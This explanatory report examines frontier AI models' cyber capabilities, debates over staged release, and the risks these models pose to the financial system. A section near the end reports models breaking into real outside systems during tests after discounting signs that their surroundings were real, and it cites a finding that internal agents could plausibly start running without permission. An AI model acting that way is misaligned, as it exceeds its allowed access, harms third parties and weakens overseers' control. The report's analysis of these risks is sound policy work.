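Saxe argues that defenders were already doing badly before AI. When his employers tested their own security by having people try to break in, the testers succeeded alarmingly often. If attackers can usually get in already, he reasons, knowing about more flaws adds little to their power. Defenders have far more work than their staff can do, so they would gain much more from software that finds and repairs weaknesses. Because nobody knows who will build the best defensive tools, he wants students and hobbyists to have the models, as well as company security teams.

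A short list of partners also leaves out specialist knowledge. In their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie point out that Anthropic's first partners mostly make widely used software, which models also know best from training. Mythos would probably do worse on regional banking software or medical devices. An attacker who knew such a system well could make up for that weakness, while its defenders might have no access to the model. Schneier and Lie, however, call for structured access for researchers and specialists, not general release.

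Even an invitation did not guarantee access. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free data-transfer program that Apple includes in every copy of macOS. In a post excerpted on Bubbles, he recalls that he signed a contract for Mythos, waited for weeks, and was then offered a scan run by someone else.

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Safety filters kept the company's staff from using American frontier models to investigate, so they turned to a Chinese open model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, says in Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) that attackers "obviously don't respect any guardrails". The incident is good evidence that filters can hinder defenders in an emergency, but weaker evidence against staged release, because a team already in one of the verified-user schemes might have had a less restricted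 model ready.

Saxe notes that AI had not produced a surge in successful attacks by June. But developers were still restricting the models that were best at writing exploits, so this doesn't show what would have happened without the restrictions. He also cites earlier scares over security tools such as Metasploit, a free toolkit for breaking into systems, and says he thinks these tools helped defenders more than attackers. Moussouris recalls that US export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s led browsers and websites to use weak encryption, which helped thieves. Metasploit is the closer comparison to AI models because encryption mainly protects whoever uses it, but people still had to know how to use Metasploit.

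A better reply to the argument about excluded defenders is that many of them lack people more than tools. Stenberg (2026) describes how curl's maintainers, worn down by vulnerability reports, accepted none in July. They then scheduled 22 security fixes for a single release on 14 October, including one for the first flaw they had rated "high" since 2023. Giving a stronger model to more bug hunters would lengthen such backlogs of unfixed flaws unless the hunters also sent good patches. Saxe expects AI to eventually do much of the repair work, but concedes that this will need an enormous amount of innovation.

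### Warnings as marketing and as a route to favourable rules

Six months before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos, Sacks accused the company of exploiting fear. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes his charge that it was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Sacks argues that Anthropic frightens governments into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would shut out start-ups and open models. In August 2026 he called the agency he expected this to produce "a DMV for AI", after the offices that issue driving licences in the US.

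Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar complaint about Mythos in April. He compared Anthropic to a company that builds a bomb and then offers to sell a shelter for $100 million, but only to customers it picks. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* also quotes him as acknowledging that some of the safety concerns were real. Altman was talking about a competitor, and OpenAI withheld its own GPT-5.4-Cyber from the public that month. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites Financial Times sources who said that Anthropic was waiting until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. If so, Anthropic got credit for caution when it would have had to delay the release anyway.

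Amodei answers the charge about rules by saying Anthropic tries to propose measures that slow the largest developers and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has backed exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or cover only the most advanced models. This is a good answer for start-ups but a weaker one for a developer of open models that reaches the frontier. Amodei offers such developers only "rules of the road" that leave room for open models. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though it regulates them, but a restaurant costs far less to open than a frontier AI company.

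A company can profit from a true warning, so none of this settles whether the danger was real. If Anthropic exaggerated what Mythos could do, holding it back protected nobody. Testing other models on the same tasks is the way to find out.

### Can weaker models do what Mythos did?

Two security companies tried this in April. Anthropic had published details of several Mythos discoveries that the software's makers had since patched, and each company gave some of them to models that anyone could use.

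AISLE gave the models more help. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by its founder Stanislav Fort, describes how the company cut out the faulty code, explained what the code did, and in some cases hinted at the kind of error to consider. Each model answered a single question and had no tools. All eight, including a small model that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), found a serious flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system. Only one fully worked out a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system.

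Vidoc Security's test came closer to a real search. *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* explains that the team chose the file but the model divided it into sections. A separate AI agent then examined each section and could open other files to check suspected flaws. Vidoc ran each of its two models three times on every flaw.

| Flaw in | AISLE: code isolated, some hints | Vidoc: Claude Opus 4.6 | Vidoc: GPT-5.4 |
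|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD (operating system) | Found by 8 of 8 models | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| OpenBSD (operating system) | Fully explained by 1 of 8 | Found in 3 of 3 | Found in 0 of 3 |
| Botan (encryption library) | Not tested | Found in 3 of 3 | Found in 3 of 3 |
| FFmpeg (video software) | Not tested | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL (encryption library) | Not tested | Partial | Partial |

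Both companies knew where the flaws were, which is the main weakness of their tests. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that AISLE's models were told where to look and what to look for. Fort lists a similar limitation and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an unaided scan. Vidoc told its models less, but it still picked the file that contained the flaw. Each file cost less than $30 to scan, so scanning 10,000 files could cost up to $300,000, and someone would have to sort through the false alarms.

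False alarms were a serious problem. After a reader reported that one of the small models still saw a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, Fort tested the models three times each on the broken and repaired versions. Only one model called the repaired code safe every time, while three called it vulnerable every time. A model that gives the same answer for both versions is not much use to a busy maintainer. Still, the models had also worked out roughly how much data the faulty code could hold before it overflowed, so they were not just guessing.

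Neither company reproduced a working exploit. Mythos's attack on FreeBSD needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but only about 304 fit in the available space, so Mythos split the instructions across 15 network requests. None of AISLE's models produced this solution. Several produced other methods, which Fort did not test.

That gap matters because exploits were a large part of Anthropic's reason for withholding the model. By Anthropic's figures, which Schneier cites, Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend, mainly in writing exploits. Epoch could not tell how much better Mythos was at finding flaws, because Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the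 search. In curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Britain's AI Security Institute, which sells no security tools, called the model "a step up" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

AISLE and Vidoc do sell such tools, and both conclude that the system around a model matters more than the model. Their tests support only the narrower claim that public models could recognise several of the showcased flaws once someone had pointed them at the right code. This weakens the case for withholding a model that finds flaws, but not the case for withholding one that writes exploits. It also weakens the argument about excluded defenders, because a small bank's software supplier can start without Mythos if cheap public models can do much of the searching. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend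 against AI-powered hacks* (2026) notes that AISLE found six of 18 recently disclosed curl flaws with its own system.

### Officials as gatekeepers

Officials who help choose early users can reward companies they know and punish companies they dislike. Releasing a model to everyone takes away that choice.

There is plenty of evidence that the administration disliked Anthropic. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Kahn names Sacks among the advisers who had publicly attacked the company, which makes him an awkward ally for people who worry about official favouritism. After the June order, Senator Mark Warner questioned in CyberScoop whether "objective national security concerns" were behind it. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos suggests that officials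 either panicked over something they did not fully understand or were punishing a company that "has not bent the knee".

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that open-ended orders could extend officials' control to other aspects of AI, including "content-related matters" (quoted in Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

The charge that officials favour large firms is less well supported. Anthropic, not the government, chose Microsoft, Apple and the other early partners. Axios reported in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) that the White House urged Anthropic in late April not to widen access, but this shut out large firms as well as small ones. Officials approved early users of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June without publishing their criteria, so outsiders cannot tell whether they considered a firm's size.

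Written rules would deal with much of this without opening the model to everyone. Stamos himself makes this point by comparing the situation to aviation. When the US aviation regulator grounds a Boeing aircraft, Boeing knows why and what it must fix, but in mid-June Anthropic did not know how to get Fable back.

### The lead over China and the pull of foreign models

Trump cited America's lead over China as his reason for postponing the executive order in May. Lennett reports that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had lobbied against the draft overnight, and that Sacks reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted". Sacks later predicted that American models would wait in line for approval while Chinese models faced no such constraint.

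There is better evidence that restrictions push users towards foreign models. On 16 June, four days after the order against Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM 5.2, which anyone may download and use. Stamos put it only a couple of percentage points behind Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a number of coding tasks. He also cited the security engineer Niels Provos, who expects companies to keep an open model as a backup because they can no longer rely on American suppliers for critical work. By August the British government was studying the effects of losing access to American models, according to a Financial Times report that Kahn summarises.

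However, most of this damage comes from withdrawing a model that people already use. Stamos thought it lucky that Fable had been public for only a few days, because companies had not yet built important systems on it. Companies cannot build on an unreleased model, so a slow release does not break their systems. The developer loses sales, but it can still use the model in its own research, so the country's technical lead need not shrink.

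Some advocates of open models even welcome a delay. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that a country that banned open models would lose its influence over them to whichever country built the best ones. Yet he calls it "a total blessing" that open models take 6 to 18 months to match closed ones. He also estimates, very roughly, that running a model of Mythos's size would take about 100 high-end chips and cost $10,000 a day, which would be too expensive for most small banks as well as most teenagers.

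### What would justify holding a model back

People who hold this view treat release as the default and think anyone who wants a delay has to justify it. Saxe would accept locking models down if there were evidence that attackers were gaining more than defenders. But a rise in break-ins would show up only after release, when it would be too late to restrict a model whose weights were already public.

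Stamos and his co-signatories rely on a comparison that developers can make earlier, arguing that restricting a model makes little sense if other public models can do the same things. On their evidence, restricting Fable makes little sense, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Chinese models could match what Amazon's researchers had got it to do. But Stamos says in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks. By that standard, Anthropic had good reason to restrict Mythos in April, at least until a public model caught up.

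## How large a cyber risk frontier models pose to the financial system

Comparing a new model with public ones shows whether restricting it keeps anything from attackers, but not how much damage attackers could do to the financial system with either kind of model. Supporters of quick release and the authorities that oversee banks disagree widely about the likely damage. Saxe thinks attackers who can already get in gain little from knowing about more flaws. But the ESRB raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to the Banque de France's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

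Saxe and the ESRB are partly answering different questions. Saxe asks how much attackers gain, while the ESRB asks whether break-ins, or hurried attempts to prevent them, could stop many institutions from working at once. A hundred separate thefts from a hundred banks would be expensive, but the banks would open the next morning. One failure in a payment system they all use could do more harm, even if nobody stole anything.

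### From bulk discovery to moved deposits

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) explains how the risk arises in the June warning, and its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) gives more detail. The explanation starts with the number of software flaws. Critical flaws in commercial software used to be fairly rare, because finding them took skilled people a long time. Banks could therefore rank flaws by severity, likelihood of attack and the damage they might cause, then fix the worst immediately and leave the rest for later.

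That system works badly when models find many flaws at once. Each flaw needs its own risk assessment, so the people who rank them become a bottleneck. A model can also chain several minor flaws into a serious attack, so the flaws that a bank has put off fixing may be dangerous in combination. Epoch AI notes that two companies that tested Mythos Preview, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, saw it chain flaws in this way.

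The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) gives figures on how many software flaws are being found and fixed. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them to the maintainers of 281 projects. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. The security company Palo Alto Networks listed 26 flaws in its May update instead of the usual handful.

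A long queue is more dangerous when attackers can act quickly. The ESRB estimates that experts used to need days or weeks to build a working attack from a flaw, and that frontier models need minutes or hours. Banks had relied on that delay. The ESRB warns of "unpatchable time windows", in which an attacker can work backwards from a patch to an exploit before a bank can install the patch. Suppose the maker of payment software used by forty banks releases a patch at noon on Monday. If a careful bank needs three days to test it and an attacker with a good model needs six hours to write an exploit, the bank is exposed from Monday evening until Thursday.

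Installing an update without testing it is risky, because a faulty update can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The ESRB cites estimates that this cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion. The Bank of England expects faster patching to cause more errors and outages in all three of its scenarios for the coming years, including the one in which defenders stay ahead of attackers.

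This complicates the case for staged release, because defenders who get a model first will find the flaws and fill the queue of repairs. Keeping the model from attackers does not prevent outages caused by rushed repairs, although a developer can at least control how fast it reports what its model has found.

When banks share suppliers, a problem that hits one bank can hit all of them. Suppose each of the forty banks has a 1% chance of an outage in any month. If every outage has a separate cause, the chance that ten or more banks go down in the same month is less than one in a hundred billion. If every outage comes from software they share, there is a 1% chance that all forty go down together. Both cases average 0.4 outages a month, so a bank that looked only at its own record would see no difference.

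EU rules require most financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, which should help supervisors find such dependencies. But the ESRB acknowledges in its note that the registers may miss suppliers further down the chain, including providers of widely used free components. Banks also use the same cryptography, and in December Anthropic and OpenAI announced newly found weaknesses in it. The ESRB worries most about clearing houses and settlement systems because few alternatives exist if one of them stops. The Bank of England adds that a shared supplier might shut down as a precaution, which would cut off its customers just as an attack would.

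The last step is a loss of trust. Repeated outages, even short ones, could make the system look fragile and lead people to move their money somewhere that seems safer, such as another country. A depositor who expects others to withdraw their money has a good reason to do so first, though the ESRB's note calls such reactions irrational.

The later steps in this account have less evidence behind them. Software makers' own figures show the large number of flaws, and tests show how quickly models write exploits. The claims that an incident would spread across institutions and that depositors would pull their money out are mostly inference. The ESRB acknowledges that cyber incidents in finance have usually stayed within one institution. It argues that this was because attacks rarely succeeded or overlapped and advanced attacks were expensive, and that models weaken these protections.

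Its note describes three invented scenarios and attaches no likelihood to any of them.

| Scenario | Attackers | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of trust | Criminal groups | Small and medium-sized banks, other financial firms, crypto companies | One bank fails and authorities step in; some crypto companies go bankrupt; customers of small banks move to larger ones |
| Long-term spying | A few highly capable states | Large banks, central banks and supervisors | Services keep running, but EU banks lose secrets and then business |
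| Coordinated disruption | A hostile state, later joined by criminals | Payment, clearing and settlement systems | Core services fail during a disinformation campaign, with severe and lasting damage |

Only the last scenario is a system-wide crisis, and it requires that intelligence agencies misjudge the attacker's target, EU institutions have no comparable model, and the backup arrangements fail. The first scenario seems much more likely, because criminals already attack small firms for money. It would hurt the customers and owners of those firms without threatening the payment system.

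The two authorities also disagree somewhat about whether attackers or defenders gain more from the models at present. The ESRB sees a "decisive" advantage for attackers in the short to medium term, because rules, old systems and slow suppliers hold defenders back. The Bank of England thinks defenders may for now find frontier models easier to use than attackers do, because developers restrict access and the models are expensive to run at scale. The Bank's worst case requires models to improve quickly, attackers to get them quickly and banks to adapt slowly. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, by a co-author of Epoch AI's review of Mythos, takes a position between the two. It predicts that AI will eventually favour defenders in the search for flaws, after a difficult 2026 and 2027 in which patches reach users too slowly.

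### What happens if an attacker overwrites the data

A bank's records survive most outages, even if customers cannot see their balances for a day. If an attacker overwrites the records, the bank has to restore an older copy, check that the attacker did not tamper with that copy too, and work out every payment made since it was saved. Until it finishes, neither the bank nor its customers can be sure who owns what.

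The British government was planning for such an attack before Mythos existed. The Cabinet Office's *Malicious attack*, as it stood in October 2024, describes a hostile state or criminals attacking one financial market infrastructure, such as a payment system or clearing house. The attack overwrites data on hard drives and infects them with malicious software. The systems are down for at least a week and partly down for a few more weeks. People may then lose confidence in the "availability and integrity" of financial data. The ESRB's account does not include doubts about the data's integrity; in it, people move their money because services keep failing.

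This text is an entry in the National Risk Register, the public version of the UK government's assessment of the most serious risks to the country. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), each entry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The scenario is therefore meant for planning and is not a forecast. Officials judge the likelihood of malicious attacks over two years instead of the usual five because such threats change faster.

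The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, explains that AI can automate cyberattacks, making them faster and allowing less skilled people to carry them out. The new edition also adds a failure of digital systems as a separate risk, drawing on the outage of July 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* lists financial systems among the services that would shut down in a digital outage, along with communications, transport and the emergency services.

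Officials could write the scenario without frontier AI in mind, so AI could add to the risk without making the worst case any worse. It could make the same attack cheaper, or put it within reach of a criminal group that could not have carried it out before. How much cheaper the attack becomes depends on what the models can do on their own, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested in some detail.

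### Simulated attacks on company networks

AISI's hardest tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for the model to attack. In its early ranges, the model starts with access to the network, as if it had already stolen an employee's login, and then works alone. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

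Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. In AISI's April test, it took over the network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts and had also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. Both versions had the same name, so an authority that had read only the April result would have underestimated the model that Anthropic's partners were using.

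AISI had warned that both ranges were easier than real life because they had no security staff or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the NCSC, Britain's cyber agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to AFP's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never broke in.

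| Simulated network | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

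*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. At that price, a criminal could try a hundred companies for $5,000. But an error in the set-up gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching, according to Thesis9. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards, so the result applies to someone who has got around them or stolen the weights, not to an ordinary customer. In response to the result, the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

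The lack of defenders in the tests is their most important limitation for judging the risk to a large bank. Such a bank has people and software looking for intruders at all hours, and an attacker who is noticed may lose access within minutes. A small firm with nobody on duty at night is much more like Zero Energy. The tests are therefore stronger evidence about small banks and suppliers than about the largest institutions, although attackers can sometimes reach large banks through small suppliers.

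Before the December result, AISI had also estimated how quickly these abilities were growing. It gives models self-contained exercises, such as taking a program apart to find its weakness, and works out how long an expert would need for each. It then calculates the length of task, in expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the figure for the best models was doubling every eight months, but by February it had revised that to 4.7 months. In a year, 16 minutes would grow to about 45 at the slower rate and 94 at the faster one.

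Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both trends, but it is unclear by how much, because only six of the exercises would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limited the models to a small computing budget in these exercises to keep results comparable, so the results understate what the models can do. METR separately estimated a similar pace for general software work, so the trend is probably not due to AISI's choice of exercises.

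Models that anyone can download were well behind the frontier in the summer. GLM-5.2, the strongest of them that AISI had tested by then, stalled about a third of the way through The Last Ones. But its safeguards hardly hindered it, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full attempt at about $46, roughly half the cost with an older Claude model.

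Financial authorities have sometimes claimed more than these tests support. On 15 May the British finance ministry, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority said the cyber abilities of current models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). The claim was fair on speed, since GPT-5.5 needed under 11 minutes in one AISI exercise for work that took a human expert about 12 hours. It was premature on reliability, because the best model still failed four times in ten on a network without defenders. The ESRB and the Bank of England both rely heavily on AISI's tests, so their agreement about the models' abilities is not independent confirmation.

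### What Epoch AI's review adds

Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five.

Most of the tests behind that estimate measure exploitation. One, ExploitGym, gives a model descriptions of 898 real flaws in programs including a browser component and the core of the Linux operating system. The model passes if it can use a flaw to run code of its choosing on the target, which is often what an attacker needs to take control. Because so many of the tests measure exploitation, Epoch can be fairly confident about the jump in it. But only one test is explicitly about defence, so the estimate cannot show whether the same models helped defenders as much.

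Epoch counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations, including partners in Project Glasswing. In April the total was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. Extra spending, including up to $100 million of free use from Anthropic, makes the comparison harder to interpret. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's clearer advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws are serious.

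Whether the flaws were found because of a better model or a bigger budget hardly matters to a bank, which has to install the patches either way, but it matters more for release decisions. If spending explains most of the surge, a well-funded attacker could get much of the same result from older models, and withholding the newest one would protect less than the surge suggests.

Epoch also explains why some sceptics thought Mythos was nothing special. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well and that the launch of GPT-5.5 had not led to a catastrophe. Some of them relied on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger version.

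### What attackers have done so far

If frontier models were already making attacks much easier, records of exploited flaws should show some sign of it. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports, using figures from the security company VulnCheck, that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice as many as in all of 2025. Attackers had exploited about 1.4% of them, much the same share as before.

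Attackers exploited at least twice as many flaws as the year before, even though the share exploited held steady, since 1.4% of 50,000 is 700 and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. The share should have fallen if AI had mostly found trivial bugs, or if defenders had fixed the extra flaws before anyone exploited them. The steady share suggests that attackers have roughly kept pace with the growing number of flaws, possibly with AI's help.

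These figures don't measure how much harm followed. A flaw counts once whether it lets a criminal into a single office or into ten thousand companies. Attackers may yet use some of the flaws recorded in the autumn, which would raise the share. The totals also cover all kinds of software, much of which no bank uses.

Cyberattacks were already getting worse before Mythos. HM Treasury's *The Value of Resilience* notes that reports of highly significant cyber incidents rose by 50% in 2024–25. In a Bank of England survey from the first half of 2026, 82% of financial firms named cyberattack among the five biggest risks to the system, up ten percentage points since 2024. The firms answered before developers announced the latest models. A further rise in 2026 would therefore not by itself show that frontier AI was responsible.

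Evidence about attacks on banks is harder to interpret. The European Systemic Risk Board states that malicious actors already use AI to improve their attacks, but does not name a bank or describe a case. Its later note acknowledges that there is limited data on how frontier models perform in the real world. Investigators may struggle to tell whether an attacker used AI, because an exploit written by a model can look much like one written by a person. Banks also have little reason to publish what they find.

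The case for a large risk rests on strong evidence that models can compromise weakly defended networks and weaker evidence that they have harmed the financial system. This is enough to justify the banks' preparations, which would also be useful against human attackers. Whether the evidence justifies withholding a particular model depends on what that model adds to the tools attackers already have.

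### Models that broke into real systems during tests

Some of this year's break-ins involved no criminals. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between late July and early September in which its models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. The company judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. OpenAI, Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their own models.

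This is a separate risk from misuse. Limiting who may use a model does not prevent such incidents, because they happen while the developer or a tester is running the model, sometimes before any release. Isolating the tests better would help more. If a model accidentally got into a bank's systems, the bank would need a prompt call from the developer, and advance notice of a release date would not help.

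How far a model could go by itself is uncertain. The Bank of England cites METR's May conclusion that the leading companies' internal AI agents plausibly had the means to start running somewhere without permission, but could not do so robustly. METR's conclusion predates the models that solved Zero Energy.

### Fraud, dependence and trading

Frontier models could also harm the financial system without breaking into computer systems. A model that writes a convincing message in a customer's language, or holds a conversation in a relative's voice, can help a thief persuade people to send money. For payments that AI agents make on behalf of customers, the Bank of England asks how a bank would establish that the customer authorised the payment, who is liable if it was fraudulent, and where the cash would come from if many payments had to be reversed at once.

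Using AI to defend against hacking could make banks dependent on a few AI companies. If most banks use two or three models to find and fix their security flaws, a fault in one of those models, or a decision to withdraw it, affects them all. This happened on a small scale in June, when an export-control order cut off defenders' access to Mythos 5 in a single evening.

Trading is a more distant concern. Firms that let similar models manage their investments might all sell the same assets at the same time and drive prices down further. The Bank of England finds that trading firms mostly use the more autonomous systems for research, coding and surveillance rather than letting them trade on their own. It is working with the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, on a simulated market in which AI agents act as portfolio managers.

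The stated reasons for the prominent delays of 2026 were hacking, the protection of model weights, alignment and weak filters, not any of these three risks. The closest precedent for a delay over one of them is GPT-2, which OpenAI held back partly for fear of impersonation. A delay would do little about correlated trading, because the danger comes from many firms using similar models, which can only happen after release. Supervisors can address that danger directly by limiting how firms use the models.

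### What would change the estimate

A test with active defenders would be the most useful new evidence, and AISI has said it plans to build ranges with monitoring and real-time response. If GPT-6.2 Astra or a successor took over such a network without raising an alarm, the main reason for doubting that December's result applies to large banks would disappear. If it failed against active defenders, the risk to those banks would look smaller, but that would be little reassurance for a savings bank with two security staff.

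VulnCheck's percentage is also worth following, preferably for the software that banks use. If the share of exploited flaws fell while the total kept climbing, that would suggest defenders were fixing flaws before attackers could exploit them. A related measure, drawn from the Bank of England's scenarios, is the number of known flaws that firms have not yet fixed, which stays broadly stable in the best case and rises sharply in the worst. Supervisors could ask banks for this number every quarter, along with the number of outages their own patches had caused.

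The later steps of the ESRB's account can also be tested. After an outage at one bank, a central bank could check whether customers moved their deposits out of that bank and out of similar banks that had no outage. If customers stayed, the risk of a wider panic would look smaller. Exercises in which a clearing house rebuilds its records from clean copies would show whether the Cabinet Office's week of disruption is too long or too short. The Bank of England is already adding AI scenarios to its cyber tests of the financial sector.

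A year with few reported cyber incidents would be weaker evidence of low risk than it seems, because intrusions may go unrecognised. In the ESRB's spying scenario, large banks notice anomalies in their systems but generally dismiss them as noise.

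## Whether a delay gives defenders useful time

Withholding a model reduces the cyber risk to finance only if defenders use the time to fix security flaws that attackers would otherwise find. Software makers have to fix the flaws, and their customers have to install the patches, before attackers get access to the model or a comparable one. That could happen before the planned release date if the model leaks or another developer's model becomes available.

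In the best-known delay, Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview, which is less than the 90 days a software maker customarily gets to fix a single flaw. But Fable 5 had filters, and Anthropic has kept the less restricted Mythos models for vetted users ever since. The delay therefore lasted about two months for attackers who can get around the filters, and has lasted eight months so far for those who can't.

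### The Glasswing repair record

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 flaws marked as fixed in the 2 November version, only 15 more than in early September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that maintainers had received reports of another 4,866 flaws. By these figures, they had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about.

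Anthropic's own figure is three times as high, at 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts for a German AI site and found that both use Anthropic's data. The 629 are all the flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed". The higher figure is better for this purpose, because a patch works even if the maintainer never replied. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its article with an advertisement for its products. The totals had not changed by 30 November, when EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) repeated them.

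Twelve per cent is still low, and the backlog is growing. Openwall (2026), a security site, quotes the same dashboard on 22 May, when maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws. Between then and November, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. The backlog of unpatched flaws tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At 23 a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

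Some of those reports don't need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an outside check and warns that they may include false alarms. Curl's Daniel Stenberg received 45 reports, according to Poireault. Of the 34 that curl has published, VulnCheck reports that 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor, and nine were still waiting for an assessment. If curl is typical, the real backlog is much smaller than 4,458, but maintainers have to read all the reports to find out which ones matter.

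Other flaws have not reached a maintainer. Anthropic's models have produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms have reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of the reviewed findings have been sent to maintainers. Anthropic says that it and its partners have confirmed many bugs that they have not yet had the capacity to report. In October it launched a scanner that maintainers can run on their own projects, which gets findings to them sooner but leaves them to do the checking. Anthropic's disclosure policy also commits it to sending reports no faster than maintainers can absorb them. A longer delay would therefore not help with many of these flaws until somebody has time to write them up.

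Anthropic's 90-day limit still applies to any flaw it reports before January, so every flaw in the November backlog count reaches its disclosure date by 31 January 2027 unless Anthropic grants an extension. After that, attackers may be able to read about unpatched flaws without a frontier model to find them.

### What the ledger leaves out

The ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products. In an early update on the project, Anthropic reported that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. It also reported that a partner bank had used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, a benefit that a count of patches would not include.

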